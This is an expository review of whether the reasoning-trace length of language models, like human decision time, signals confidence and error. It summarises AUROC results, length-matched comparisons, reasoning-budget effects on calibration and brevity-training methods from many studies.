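The students had no reason to disguise their hesitation because their pay did not depend on what others did, and their response times were similar whether or not others could see those times. In the bargaining experiments in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), by contrast, buyers had a reason to reject offers quickly, however much they valued the item. Buyers took longer to reject an offer when they were giving up more by refusing it, so a seller who noticed the hesitation could infer that the buyer valued the item highly and keep the price up. People manipulated their timing under some conditions but not others.

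People who answer quickly to seem confident make more mistakes if they still need the time to think. Waiting after making up one's mind has less of a downside, so it may be easier to fake doubt than confidence.

An onlooker who knows how a person's preferences affect their decision times can infer a preference from a decision time. Gates and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others’ preferences*, formalize this with a drift-diffusion model and Bayesian inference. One example contrasts an instant "Yes!" with a hesitant "…yes" from someone just asked on a date. The inference also depends on the bound, or how much evidence the person needs before answering, so a quick yes is a weaker sign of enthusiasm from someone who answers everything quickly.

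### Confidence in the speed of a movement

Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, found that people could also judge someone's confidence correctly just by watching how that person moved while answering. Each observer's interpretation of the movements matched how their own movement speed changed with confidence. The researchers suggest that observers use their own motor system to make the judgment, though observers could also have learned from experience how they themselves move when they are sure.

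A later study, *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution*, included people with movement disorders so that the observers' own movement speeds would vary more. All 69 participants adjusted their estimates of the actors' confidence according to how fast the actors moved in the videos, generally judging faster actors to be more confident.

Movement time belongs to the non-decision part of response time, which the simplest drift-diffusion model treats as constant. If people move faster when they are more confident, movement time also carries information about confidence, even though the decision has already ended. Subtracting it to isolate decision time would then discard that information.

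### A slow person and a slow algorithm

Frydman and Krajbich describe earlier research in which job applicants were more likely to accept an offer that came quickly, apparently because a fast offer suggested that the employer really wanted them. But people don't always take a delay as a sign of doubt. Their response to a slow prediction depends on whether it comes from a person or a machine.

In 2020, Emir Efendić, Philippe Van de Calseyde and Anthony Evans reported seven studies, with 1,928 participants in total, of how people judge fast and slow predictions from algorithms and from other people. Participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its fast ones and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged a person's slow predictions to be more accurate.

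Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. The researchers suggest that people think prediction is hard for humans, so effort should improve the result, but easy for algorithms, so effort shouldn't matter. These beliefs about speed can be wrong. An algorithm that runs the same fixed calculation for every case may be slow only because the computer is busy, in which case the delay is not evidence of whether the prediction is right.

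If this explanation is correct, people should be more forgiving of a slow machine when they think its task is hard. For example, they might take a long pause as a good sign when a chatbot is solving a difficult mathematical problem, but as a bad sign when they have asked it for a simple fact.

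## Do longer reasoning traces mark wrong answers?

When a reasoning model takes a long time to answer, it is usually writing a long trace. In most published comparisons, longer traces end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones. The studies disagree about what causes this link and when it holds.

### Trace length against verbalized confidence

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and two with 7 billion. All six started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, so the researchers could run ordinary Qwen models for comparison. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets covering medicine, science, trivia and other subjects. One prompt asked for verbalized confidence as a phrase, another as a number, and a third as a number for the best of five guesses.

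The table gives the AUROC of each signal, averaged over the datasets and prompts. The last column is for the sum of the two signals.

| Model | Verbalized confidence | Trace length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning training | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
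| Qwen2.5-7B, no reasoning training | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

For every reasoning model, the AUROC of trace length comes within 0.03 of that of verbalized confidence. It also depends less on the prompt. Skywork-OR1's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.676 when the prompt asked for a phrase and 0.760 when it asked for a number, while the AUROC of its trace length stayed between 0.70 and 0.73. Trace length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

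The two signals were only loosely correlated, so combining them helped. To add them, the researchers rescaled each one to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within a dataset. An answer whose stated confidence and trace length are both one standard deviation above average then scores zero, the same as a typical answer. For the four larger reasoning models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

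### Is it only that hard questions take longer?

Harder questions need more steps and produce more errors, so trace length might only reflect difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested this by giving OpenThinker2 a set of 10,000 mathematical problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o had already sorted by difficulty. Within each level, including the hardest, trace length still predicted wrong answers better than chance. But GPT-4o's ratings only roughly indicate how hard the problems are for OpenThinker2, so problems at the same level may still differ a lot in difficulty.

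A stricter test compares several answers to the same question. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can reach different answers on different attempts. It wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from the MATH500 benchmark and 300 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

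For problems with both right and wrong answers, Mallappa calculated the probability that a right answer had a shorter trace than a wrong answer to the same problem. It averaged 0.715 on MATH500 and 0.636 on GSM8K. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this result, because each comparison is within a single problem. The estimates are rough, because only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers.

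The comparison also left out traces that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, which made up 17.7% of traces on MATH500. These traces have no answer and count as wrong, so including them would make some long traces wrong by definition. Devic and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens in their main comparison, and unfinished traces may have inflated their figures somewhat.

Two things could explain why length predicts errors even when the question stays the same. The model may have more difficulty on some attempts than on others, just as people's drift rates seem to vary between identical trials. Or a mistake may make the trace longer, because the model runs into a contradiction and starts again. Observational data can't separate these explanations, which is one reason to change the length on purpose.

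Training might also have created the link artificially. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same problem and rewards the better ones. The original form of GRPO divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.00025 for a 4,000-token one. Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong.

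Devic and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. Length can therefore become more informative without the bias from that division, but both rises are small, and both copies scored well below the larger reasoning models in the table. All six of those models were trained directly or indirectly on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, so they could have inherited a length bias from R1. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for Skywork-OR1.

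### Mathematics and multiple choice

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes length informative, since length was a weak signal in the ordinary Qwen models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no such difference. The study used two sizes of Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so each could be compared with itself. It also included two Olmo reasoning models and two Gemma models, which Althoubi classes as having had no reasoning training. With each Qwen3 model counted twice, there were eight models, and each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for 74,944 samples in all.

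On MATH-500, output length predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The larger Gemma model had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more closely tied to correctness in the reasoning models, but it wasn't. The answers were numbers or option letters that a program could check exactly, so a marker's preference for short or long answers can't explain the result.

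The kind of question made a much bigger difference. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. All the averages for reasoning models in the table above fall within the multiple-choice range, and most of the datasets they came from were multiple choice.

Althoubi argues that this difference in format reconciles the two studies. Length can be a good signal only if it varies a lot. A competition problem may need a few lines of working or several pages, and a model that shows its working writes more for problems that need more, with or without reasoning training. A multiple-choice question about a fact needs hardly any working. An ordinary model may answer it in a few sentences whether or not it has learned the fact, while a reasoning model tends to write out doubts about each option.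 On this account, reasoning training matters most for questions that don't require written steps.

But format can't be the whole explanation. All of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are mathematical, so the study can't separate the effect of an open answer from that of the subject. Two of Devic and colleagues' datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short factual answers without options. On these, with the phrase prompt, length had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.51 for the ordinary 32B model and 0.85 and 0.74 for OpenThinker2. Without reasoning training, then, an open answer was not enough to make length informative. Length seems to be informative when questions call for different amounts of written work.

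Lucky guesses also limit any signal on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a perfect signal of what it knows can reach an AUROC of only

highest possible AUROC = [K + (1 − K)c/2] / a

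The smaller Gemma model got 39% of the answers right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. By this formula, it answered only 18% of them without guessing, so more than half of its right answers were guesses, and no signal could have scored above about 0.74. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question and on which the models were more accurate, the limit was at least 0.98, so guessing explains little of why length was a weak signal there.

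The AUROC of length also fell more than that of most other signals when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks together, dropping by 0.079 to 0.220 depending on the model. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the same difference between kinds of question probably explains part of the fall. Typical lengths also vary between benchmarks. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model wrote about 16,100 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 4,900 on MMLU-Pro. A 7,000-token trace is short for AIME but long for MMLU-Pro, so a fixed cut-off would fail much as the 10-to-12-second rule did for eyewitnesses.

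With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per problem instead of 1,405, and their accuracy on a single attempt was 10 to 15 percentage points higher. Longer outputs therefore went with higher accuracy between the two settings, even though they went with lower accuracy within each one. People show the same reversal when they switch between hurried and careful answers.

### When other signals are mostly length

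Devic and colleagues explain the link between length and errors through the points where a trace could have gone several ways. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 1.39 nats if four tokens are equally likely. Words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait" tend to appear where entropy is high, and the researchers call them forking tokens. In their account, an unsure model writes more of these tokens and tries more alternative lines of reasoning, which makes the trace longer.

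To test this, they counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in each of OpenThinker2's traces. The count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length in the same runs. Counting one token per dataset, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, although they chose the token after seeing which one worked best.

But a longer trace contains more of almost every word, including "or", which was on one of the researchers' shorter word lists. The correlation between the count and trace length was typically above 0.8, and adding the two gave an AUROC of 0.739, hardly better than the count alone. Doubt may lengthen the trace, but the results fit equally well if the counts are just another way of measuring length.

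Althoubi tried to separate hedging from trace length by subtracting the number of hedging words that a trace of the same length usually contains. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, this lowered the AUROC of the hedge count on MATH-500 from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

This shows that the hedge count added nothing useful once length was known, but hedging may still be related to doubt. If doubt makes a model both hedge more and write more, then removing everything that hedging shares with length also removes much of the doubt. Dividing the number of hedges by the length of the trace is a gentler correction, and it gave an AUROC of 0.611. Mallappa also found that, on GSM8K, the model wrote words such as "Wait" slightly more often in wrong traces (7.7 per thousand tokens) than in right ones (6.9).

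A score based on token probabilities can also depend on length, though less obviously. DeepConf, a method for choosing among several traces, averages the model's confidence in each token over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It scores each trace by its lowest average, on the reasoning that one bad stretch can ruin an answer. In Mallappa's comparisons between answers to the same problem, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, so length alone did better on the first and roughly as well on the second. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than chance.

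The problem comes from taking a minimum. The lower of two dice throws averages 2.5, and the lowest of ten averages 1.2. In the same way, a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. Averaging over 2,048 tokens leaves some of this effect, because confidence drifts slowly over a trace and a long average preserves slow drifts. If each token's confidence were independent of the others, averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45 and nearly remove the effect.

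Mallappa confirmed this within single traces. As the examined part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the trace's tokens, which keeps every value but removes the drift.

The evidence for DeepConf is stronger in larger models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent reasoning models on four benchmarks, then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as it had to, because the answers in each group were about equally long. The AUROC for DeepConf fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. *UMAS* (2026) used four length groups for systems in which several language models work together, and the AUROC for length fell from 0.663 to 0.560.

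The two DeepConf results may differ because of what they compare, as well as the size of the models. Braun and colleagues' groups contain answers to different questions, so token probabilities could still distinguish an easy question from a hard one with an equally long answer. Mallappa compares attempts at the same question, which rules that out. Token probabilities may therefore help predict which questions a model is likely to get wrong, even if they can't pick out its best attempt at a particular question.

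### Deciding which answers to check

Trace length is most useful for deciding which answers to recheck. Suppose a model gets 71% of its answers right and length has an AUROC of 0.74, close to OpenThinker2's averages. Suppose also that the logarithms of trace length follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Rechecking the answers with the longest fifth of traces would then find about 40% of the errors, twice as many as rechecking a random fifth. Of the remaining answers, 78% would be right.

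If people recheck the answers with long traces, about 43% of those answers will be right, because long traces often end in right answers and short ones in wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.74 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer has the longer trace about a quarter of the time.

Asking the model to rate its confidence as well takes little extra compute. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.696 for length, 0.745 for verbalized confidence and 0.775 for their sum. The sum did slightly better than semantic entropy (0.741), a standard method that needs ten answers to each question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

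About a quarter of the traces contained no hedging words, and their answers were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Traces without hedges are probably short, so length may again explain part of the difference.

Trace length predicts correctness least well on the hardest questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the larger reasoning models Devic and colleagues tested got 39% to 46% of the answers right, and length had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. For the two smaller models, length did no better than chance. On MMLU, where the larger models were right about 90% of the time, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

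The drift-diffusion model has a similar weakness, since its mean decision time hardly differs between hard questions and impossible ones. Reasoning traces may likewise stop getting longer once a question is too hard for the language model, though nobody has shown that this explains the weakness of trace length as a sign of error. Lucky guesses and token limits could also contribute.

Length can also fail to reflect uncertainty that more reasoning can't resolve. In one of the ten datasets, models predict whether a person in the US census earns more than a certain amount from details such as age and education, which don't settle the answer. When the larger reasoning models were prompted to give their confidence as a number, this verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 on these questions, while length had 0.56 to 0.69.

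### Choosing among several answers

Another possible use is to improve majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. If short or confident traces more often lead to right answers, giving those answers more weight should help. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighting, including one based on length, with eight answers per problem. Weighting was not reliably better than a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Five combinations had p-values below 0.05 before correction for the number of tests, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

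The weights rarely changed the outcome. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. If six answers agree and the other two share a different answer, the two win only if their average weight is more than three times that of the six. Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on.

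Sometimes even the best way of choosing among answers could barely improve on a majority vote. In Mallappa's data, the majority vote over 16 answers was right on 92.0% of the MATH500 problems, and at least one of the 16 was right on 92.5%, so a perfect way of choosing would have solved only one more problem out of 200. GSM8K left more room for improvement, since the majority vote was right on 91.0% of problems and at least one answer was right on 98.0%, but voting among only the highest-scoring traces gave no consistent improvement there either.

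Using confidence to stop bad traces early also didn't help save computation. With half the full computation on MATH500, generating fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best rule that stopped traces when confidence dropped.

### Unfinished and hidden traces

A trace's length is known only once the model has finished. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier warning of wrong answers in how a model's uncertainty changes as it writes. Right and wrong traces overlapped in average uncertainty, but a classifier that also used the trend over the trace could tell them apart fairly well. On GSM8K, its AUROC reached 0.807 with the full trace and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. The five models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the classifier needs access to token probabilities and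 must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

Users of commercial models often can't get those probabilities, and many providers show only a summary of the trace. If a provider reports how many reasoning tokens it charged for, that number gives the trace length. Otherwise, the length of the summary can serve as a substitute. Pandey and colleagues measured summary length for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an average AUROC of 0.726, or 0.788 when combined with verbalized confidence.

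Results vary widely around this average. For Gemini alone, the AUROC of summary length was 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.61 on another, so users would need to test the signal on their own questions. They would also need to retest it after each update, because a provider could change how it writes summaries at any time.

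## Changing the length of reasoning on purpose

The correlation between long reasoning traces and wrong answers doesn't show whether writing more causes errors or whether difficulty causes both. Kiani and colleagues faced the same problem when studying decisions about moving dots, and addressed it by lengthening some decisions without adding net evidence. Separating these explanations is easier with a language model, because researchers can write part of its reasoning themselves, interrupt it or limit its length.

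### Twenty thousand tokens of counting

Braun and colleagues lengthened a model's reasoning without adding anything relevant. They put 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, to Google's Gemma 4 and recorded its answers without reasoning. They then filled the reasoning space with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), followed by the same answer. At every length they checked that the model would still have given that answer. Since it always would have, a good measure of confidence should have changed very little.

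Trace length fails this test by definition, because it would rank the answer "white", when given after 20,000 tokens of counting, among the least trustworthy. How each of the other scores changed depends on how it combines tokens.

| Score | What it uses | Effect of more counting |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprise, TokUR | A sum over all tokens | Uncertainty keeps rising |
| Mean surprise, mean entropy, DeepConf | An average over all tokens | Score drifts towards the value for counting |
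| First-token probability | One token | Almost none |
| U-Space alignment | The model's internal state when reasoning ends | A modest change, then level |

The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 50%, which is a surprise of 0.69, and each counting token has a surprise of 0.01. If the model writes 20,000 counting tokens before the answer, the sum is about 200.7 and the average is about 0.01. The sum makes the model look very unsure and the average makes it look almost certain, although the probability of the answer is still 50%.

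The same difference shows up in ordinary traces. TokUR, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its weights are slightly disturbed, had an AUROC of 0.696 across three models. When Braun and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, this fell to 0.602, while the AUROC of mean entropy fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. Much of TokUR's success seems to have come from length. However, a score that isn't affected by length isn't necessarily useful. First-token probability barely changed in the counting test, but its AUROC on ordinary traces was only 0.533.

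The experiment shows that a long trace need not make an answer less reliable, but it used one model and very easy questions, and counting is not reasoning. Researchers have to compare traces the model wrote itself to find out what its own extra reasoning does.

### The same plan at different lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models many times on the same questions. For each model, they paired a short trace with one that took the same approach to the problem but was at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model judged whether the approaches matched, with the numbers hidden.

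In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. This link nearly disappeared when traces shared the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer trace in a same-plan pair was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark (95% confidence interval: 0 to 1 point). The difference was 0.7 points when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead.

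Some models were exceptions and did better with the longer version. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, were 1.9 points more accurate with it. Models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with the same recipe showed no such gain. Some models without reasoning training also did better with longer traces on grade-school problems, by 7.9 points in one case.

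If writing more caused errors, the longer trace in each pair would have been wrong more often, but it wasn't. Something else that differs between attempts seems to make a trace both longer and more likely to be wrong. A change of plan is a good candidate. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that phrases marking such a change, like "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

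Even as a symptom, length can be a useful signal, because someone who sees a long trace doesn't usually know whether the model had trouble finding a plan, and the length is a hint that it did. Wang and Reid deliberately removed that hint by matching plans.

Matching plans also held the question fixed, so harder questions may explain part of the original correlation. But they can't fully explain it in every model. Mallappa compared attempts at the same problem without matching plans and found that the shorter ones were right more often. The model in that study belongs to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, where longer traces were slightly better when the plan was the same. So within one family, longer attempts can be worse overall but better when the plan is held fixed. Struggling with a problem and checking the work carefully both add tokens, but they have opposite effects on accuracy.

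Wang and Reid's analysis of the extra tokens fits this. A language model labelled what the longer trace in each pair had added, without knowing which trace was right. Added checking was more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was incorrect, both in the DeepSeek models and in other reasoning models. Added restatement and elaboration were not. In a separate experiment, models answered from rewritten traces, and wordier versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. When the researchers hid all the numbers, wordier reasoning helped more, but filler of the same length did not help.

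The experiment doesn't show whether the error or the extra length comes first. Either order would usually produce traces with different plans, so the matched pairs would not include them.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

If trace length is the counterpart of decision time, the model should still be deciding for most of the trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They cut off a finished trace after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. The resulting sequence of answers starts with the one the model gives before any reasoning and shows where the answer last changed.

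Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The table shows the results for each task, ignoring changes that the model soon reversed.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 867 | 43% |
| Numerical answers | 24% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 | 45% |
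| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 856 | 57% |

Counting every brief change would lower the average from 760 to about 550 tokens. But these averages seem to leave out queries where the answer never changed, for which the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning. If those queries were included, nearly all the reasoning about which tool to use would come after the answer had settled, instead of 57%.

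Total length therefore overstates how long the model took to settle on an answer, much as response time overstates decision time. A constant number of extra tokens wouldn't change the AUROC, but a variable number adds noise unless the extra tokens are themselves informative. They might be informative if a model checks its answer for longer when it is less sure.

But a settled answer is not necessarily a finished decision. An interruption reveals which answer is ahead, and in the drift-diffusion model one option can be ahead for a long time before the evidence reaches the bound. The average time between the last change of leader and the decision is

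(a/v) × coth(av) − 1/v²

where coth is 1/tanh. With the bound at 1, this is 35% of the mean decision time for the hard question used earlier (v = 0.5) and 56% for the easy one (v = 2). These shares are similar to those in the table, even though the observer in the model gathers evidence until the very end and explains nothing afterwards. So the tokens after the last change could be explanation, as the paper's title suggests, or they could be the reasoning that the model needs before it is sure enough to stop.

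Stopping the reasoning early is a better test of whether those tokens matter. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, whether its current answer would be its final one. Using the classifier to stop the reasoning saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. This suggests that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary for accuracy.

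Later reasoning can also do harm. Lee and colleagues found traces in which the model reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one, so the extra length in those traces contributed to the error.

### Larger budgets and confidence in wrong answers

A reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may use before it answers. Several studies report that more reasoning makes models more confident in wrong answers, while others find that it makes the models' confidence more useful. The studies disagree partly because they measure confidence in different ways.

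Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured confidence by the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. They tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Reasoning tended to raise this probability for both right and wrong answers.

They scored confidence with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. On MathVista, a set of math questions about images, reasoning raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-VL-8B from 64% to 70% but lowered the ratio for answer probability from 0.43 to 0.22.

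Their explanation is that the trace usually contains the answer before the model gives its final answer, which makes that answer easy to predict even if the trace is wrong. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in traces for OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, and recalculated the probabilities. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

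Among answers given with reasoning, longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure Welch and colleagues used, so length was not responsible for the rise in confidence. At least one measure improved with reasoning. When they took ten answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed, the ratio on MathVista rose from 0.345 to 0.684.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied verbalized confidence instead. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 factual and mathematical questions and controlled how long it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it tried to stop too soon and cutting it off when it reached its token budget. Without reasoning, its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.56. A budget of a few hundred tokens raised this to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95%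 for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84 but raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers can't fully explain the improvement.

Podolak and Verma suspected that DeepSeek's stated confidence was a summary of the alternatives it had written down. They gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The spread of those estimates predicted errors almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851 at the longest budget. They conclude that the model has to explore possible answers before it can report its confidence, because it has no hidden estimate to report.

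This conclusion is too strong. The two scores correlated at only 0.57. DeepSeek was also prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence while it reasoned, which would put much of what it later reported into the trace. And in Welch and colleagues' experiments, answer probabilities ranked answers fairly well before any reasoning. Those were different models, but the result shows that a model can hold information about its likely accuracy before it writes anything. It may still need to reason to put that information into words.

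### Within a setting and between settings

Longer traces can go with less confidence across questions even if more reasoning on any one question raises confidence. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 200 tokens, 85% sure | 1,000 tokens, 95% sure |
| Hard question | 600 tokens, 60% sure | 3,000 tokens, 80% sure |

At either budget, the harder question gets a longer trace and a less confident answer. Raising the budget also lengthens the trace, but it makes the answer to either question more confident. The 1,000-token answer has the highest confidence of the four, yet someone who saw only the lengths would judge it less confident than the 600-token one.

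People show the same reversal between hurried and careful answers, and between Koriat's two kinds of effort. A larger reasoning budget resembles a higher bound in the drift-diffusion model, except that it doesn't always make answers more accurate.

In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets usually helped, but LLaMA-3 8B went from a right answer to a wrong one at some larger budget on 25.8% of the science questions in GPQA. Some of these reversals happened only because the model ran out of tokens.

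Longer reasoning can make a model overconfident by raising its confidence without improving its accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort because it was unsure. With longer reasoning, it gave a wrong answer with more confidence. In general, its wrong answers appeared earlier in longer traces, and it repeated them more often, frequently with invented details.

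Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that overconfidence grew with the reasoning budget. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident experts had been in statements from the United Nations' climate reports, on a scale from low to very high, and the model tended to overestimate the experts' confidence. The task tested the model's judgement of how well established a claim is, not its confidence in its own answer.

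Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four reasoning budgets, and report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget. They also report calibration errors of 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the three budgets that allowed reasoning. Calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. The two sets of figures therefore can't both be right if they describe the same answers.

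Other studies found the opposite effect. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), where models forecast quantities by giving a range, higher reasoning effort generally made the ranges narrower and better calibrated. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got harder, but those that reasoned briefly stayed confident while finding fewer solutions.

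These results may differ because models use the extra tokens differently. If a model brings up alternatives, as in Podolak and Verma's account, its stated confidence should fall when some of them are plausible. If it keeps returning to one answer, its confidence should rise whether the answer is right or not. The studies also measure different things. After reasoning, the confidence of Podolak and Verma's model separated right from wrong answers much better, but the model was still badly overconfident about its mistakes, at about 80%.

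### Rewarding short reasoning

Long traces use a lot of compute, so developers increasingly train models to keep them short. This can make length a weaker signal of confidence, depending on which traces the training shortens. In the earlier example of AUROC, three right answers took 1, 2 and 4 seconds and two wrong ones took 3 and 6. Halving every time leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Capping every time at 2 seconds lowers it to 0.67, because four of the five answers are then tied.

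*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three common methods, and they should affect the signal differently:

- ThinkPrune sets a maximum length during training. This could squeeze the longest traces together, like the cap in the example.
- L1 gives the model a target length for each problem and penalizes it for missing the target in either direction. The better this works, the more the length reflects the target instead of the problem.
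- A group length penalty compares each trace with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Hard problems can still have longer traces than easy ones, but attempts at the same problem may become more alike.

Some developers reward brevity only when the answer is right. In training *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, its developers gave shorter right answers more weight and put no length pressure on wrong ones. This could strengthen the signal by widening the difference in length between right and wrong traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty on the tokens a model writes after it first reaches the right answer. That should bring total length closer to the number of tokens the model needed to reach the answer.

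A model whose reasoning length better predicts its errors is not necessarily a better model. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a brevity bonus, which was full for the shortest right answer to a problem and half for a right answer twice as long. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was almost the same as with identical training without the bonus (56.9% against 57.0%), but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. The researchers attribute the model's weakness on AIME problems to a limited ability to recover from wrong intermediate answers. Recoveries tend to produce long traces with right answers, and in those cases length wrongly suggests an error. If a model stopped correcting itself, length could therefore become a better predictor of errors because the model would get more of those problems wrong.

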